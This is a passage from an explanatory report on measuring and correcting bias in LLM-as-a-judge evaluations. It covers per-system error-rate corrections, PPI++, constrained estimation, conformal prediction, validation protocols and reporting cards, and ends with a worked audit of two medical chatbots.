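If a grader accepts correct answers at the same rate for two systems, and also accepts wrong answers at the same rate for both, the corrected gap between the systems is the observed gap divided by J, the difference between those two rates. This correction can widen the gap but can't change which system is ahead, so a tester who wrongly assumes the rates are the same for both systems will magnify any false lead.

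*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
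| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw ratings put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Because J was 0.09 for one of the models, it is best to make no claim from these ratings.

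Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share the rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both graders Fiedler tried. The shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other.

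A tester therefore needs enough human labels for each system. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the ratings for two experimental conditions separately, using 48 labelled examples for each, and the interval for the difference included zero. The paper notes that more labels would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the error rates in the labelled examples also apply to the examples under test.

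### Limiting how bad the grader can be

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood estimation for when human labels are scarce. The method estimates a model's failure rate, the share of bad answers the grader flags, and the share of good answers it flags by mistake. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation finds the three values that make all the human and AI labels most probable, but with few human labels it can produce implausible rates for the grader.

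Shen and colleagues therefore limit each error rate to a range that the human labels support, by default a 75% credible interval. For example, if the grader flagged 18 of the 20 bad answers in the labelled sample, the estimated share of bad answers it flags must fall between roughly 78% and 94%. The range narrows with more labels.

The method assumes that the human-labelled answers and the rest are independent random samples of one model's output, and that the grader's error rates are the same throughout. A second version relaxes the last assumption by grouping answers by the grader's confidence and estimating the rates for each group. If a range excludes the true error rate, the estimate will be biased. Shen and colleagues show, for the simpler case of fixed error rates, that collecting more data does not remove this bias. When only 5% of answers fail, a mistake about the false-alarm rate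 shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal mistake about the share of bad answers flagged.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and the version with groups reduced it by up to about 30%. Typical error therefore fell by up to about 5% and 16%, with the largest reductions when labels were scarcest. These gains are modest, and the theory behind them is incomplete because the ranges come from the same human labels that the method uses to estimate the failure rate.

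### Deciding which single ratings to trust

For single ratings, a tester can use conformal prediction, which replaces a score with a set of scores that should include the human one. Gupta and Kumar applied it to summaries rated from 1 to 5. For a 90% guarantee, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect items that both people and the grader have scored, and record the gap between the two scores on each.
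2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest. With 99 items, take the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new item, include every score within that threshold of the grader's score.

If the threshold is 1 and the grader gives a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5. The set will include the human score at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new items resemble the old ones. This holds even for a poor grader, but the sets will be larger.

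All 16 combinations of four graders and four criteria met the 90% target. The average set contained about three scores for relevance, between 3 and 4.5 for coherence, and between 4.5 and 5 for fluency and factual consistency. A tester should exclude any rating whose set includes all five possible scores, because such a set provides no information.

Gupta and Kumar also recommend using the size of the set to decide which individual ratings to trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The correlation between set size and error was 0.58 across all graders and criteria, but only between −0.01 and 0.34 within a single criterion. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between criteria.

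Gupta and Kumar use the same threshold for all items, so the size of a set depends only on the grader's score. With a threshold of 1, a score of 5 gives a set of two scores and a score of 3 gives a set of three, however easy or difficult the summary is to judge. They suggest accepting ratings with sets of one or two, which at this threshold means accepting every 1 and every 5. The sets could be more useful for single ratings if the threshold were adjusted to each item's difficulty, which Gupta and Kumar leave to future work.

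A simpler warning sign is jury majority strength, the share of graders that give the most common verdict. *Jagged Judges* measured how often nine models abandoned their verdicts under pressure, and the strength of the majority among their first verdicts was the best of three predictors. Its correlation with how often verdicts on an item changed averaged 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for a grader's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when the order of two arguments changed. Smaller majorities were associated with more changes in all 84 combinations of task and type of pressure.

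These results show that a split jury predicts unstable verdicts, but not that it predicts wrong ones. The same nine models supplied the first verdicts and the changes, so the correlation might be lower for a grader outside the jury. A tester can reasonably send split items to a person, but a unanimous jury can still be wrong.

### How discounting can mislead

Even justified discounts can distort a result if the developer applies them selectively. Suppose half of 100 answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, or 60 in total. The developer has people review only the 40 fails, and they rightly overturn five. The pass rate rises to 65%, although the true rate is 50%, because nobody looked for the 15 bad answers among the passes. A developer who wants to review only part of the results should choose a random sample of passes and fails.

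In the catalogue study, the grader made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was only 4 points off. Correcting just the 16 would have left it 4 points off in the opposite direction.

Excluding hard cases is a less obvious form of selection, because the remaining ratings may all be accurate but describe an easier test. Suppose a model gives good answers to 54 of 60 easy questions and 16 of 40 hard ones, a true rate of 70%. If the tester drops 30 of the hard questions because graders disagree about them, and four of the remaining ten have good answers, the rate rises to 83%. To correct this, the tester can have people judge the 30 excluded answers, or a random sample of them, and give the results 30% of the weight in the overall rate. Without those judgments, the tester can only report a range, from 58% if all the excluded answers are bad to 88% if all are good.

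Another hazard is choosing the method or cut-off after seeing the results. In Fiedler's biology data, someone promoting Qwen could report a 33-point lead from the shared correction, while someone promoting Gemma could report a 15-point lead from PPI++. Both methods are respectable, and both intervals exclude zero. Fiedler warns against picking the most favourable estimate and advises weakening the claim when the diagnostics are poor. Testers can guard against this by writing down the method, cut-offs and exclusion rules before they see which system benefits.

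### Protocols and reporting cards

Several groups have published procedures for checking a grader. The most concrete is the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol in *Reliability without Validity*, which has five steps:

1. Report agreement corrected for chance as the main figure.
2. Show every pair of answers in both orders and report the net position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off.
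4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

The protocol requires few resources and would catch a grader that is consistent but prefers whichever answer comes first. It doesn't include separate error rates for good and bad answers, which a tester needs to correct the ratings, and it includes the net position bias but not the flip rate. The study's cut-offs aren't based on how serious different mistakes would be.

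The researchers committed to the 0.95 and 0.10 cut-offs before testing the newest models, when they predicted that at least one grader would exceed both. But the two graders that exceeded them were older models, so the researchers may already have had those results.

*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, consists of 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final grader and its evaluation. It sets no cut-offs. Several questions address selective reporting: whether the test set included hard cases, whether the researchers reported the trial phase's results, whether they changed the criteria afterwards, and what made them stop. A reader could use the answers to detect a grader that its developers had adjusted until it gave the result they wanted. Another question is whether the concept is suitable for evaluation at all, which no agreement statistic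 can show. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a similar checklist, which starts with whether the model graded other models' output or labelled text from elsewhere.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) focuses on the decision to release a system, with criminal justice as its main example. The team fills in a new card after each round of testing and records every threshold and weight and the reason for it. The grader scores each output several times and should come from a different model family. Release requires a minimum score on every criterion as well as on average, so a system can't make up for poor accuracy with good style. The card also reports the gap between the grader's and the human reviewers' average scores on each criterion, so the team can see where people still need to check.

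Two of the options that Komarla and Szymanski allow are risky. A team may average the AI and human scores, but if the AI grader is ten points too generous, the average will still be five points too generous. A team may also leave out the human scores on a criterion when reviewers don't agree well enough, so the AI grader alone scores the most disputed criteria. Komarla and Szymanski recognise that low agreement can reflect an unclear criterion or a real dispute among experts, and require the team to record which explanation it accepted. In a real dispute, reporting the spread of human scores is better than relying on the grader.

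The three procedures complement one another. The protocol specifies tests, *LLJ Cards* documents how the grader was created, and *MERCI Cards* records who decided what and why. Fiedler's checklist adds the acceptance rates, J for each system and the intervals.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company is testing two medical chatbots, A and B, with a grader from the same model family as A. The company wants to know which chatbot is better and whether it can send passing answers to patients without a human check. It considers sending a bad answer nine times as serious as holding back a good one, so it will accept at most a 10% chance that a passing answer is bad. It writes down this limit, the tests and the method of analysis before it runs the grader.

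The grader passes 78% of 1,800 answers from A and 70% of 1,800 from B. The company starts with the tests that don't require many human labels:

| Test | Result | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | 4% of verdicts change | Uses single runs, since repetition would gain little |
| Reword the instruction | 9% of verdicts change, and both pass rates rise by about a point | Keeps the comparison, and notes an average error of at least 4.5% |
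| Insert a dangerous mistake into 100 good answers from each chatbot | The grader still passes 38 of A's answers and 12 of B's | Plans separate human labels for A and B |

The last result suggests that the grader's bias differs between the chatbots. The company hides the chatbots' names from the grader, but the grader may still respond to a familiar style. Doctors then label 200 more randomly chosen answers from each chatbot without seeing the grader's verdicts.

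| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that the grader passed | 133 of 140 | 133 of 140 |
| Bad answers that the grader passed | 24 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

Both chatbots gave good answers 70% of the time in the sample. If the company pooled the labels and used one pair of acceptance rates, 95% and 25%, the correction would increase A's observed lead from 8 points to 11. Using PPI++ with separate labels for each chatbot, the company estimates 69.7% for A and 70.4% for B, with a margin of about 6 points on the difference. The doctors' labels alone would have given a margin of 9 points, so the AI ratings deserve some weight, but they don't support the claim that A is better.

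The company can send each of chatbot B's passing answers without a check, but a doctor has to read chatbot A's first. In the labelled sample, 24 of A's 157 passes were wrong (15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 22%), compared with six of B's 139 (4%, with an interval of about 2% to 9%).

As a further precaution, the company runs two graders from other model families on B's answers and has a doctor read any passing answer that either of them fails. It doesn't use the doctor's findings to revise B's pass rate, because nobody has read the failing answers in the same way.
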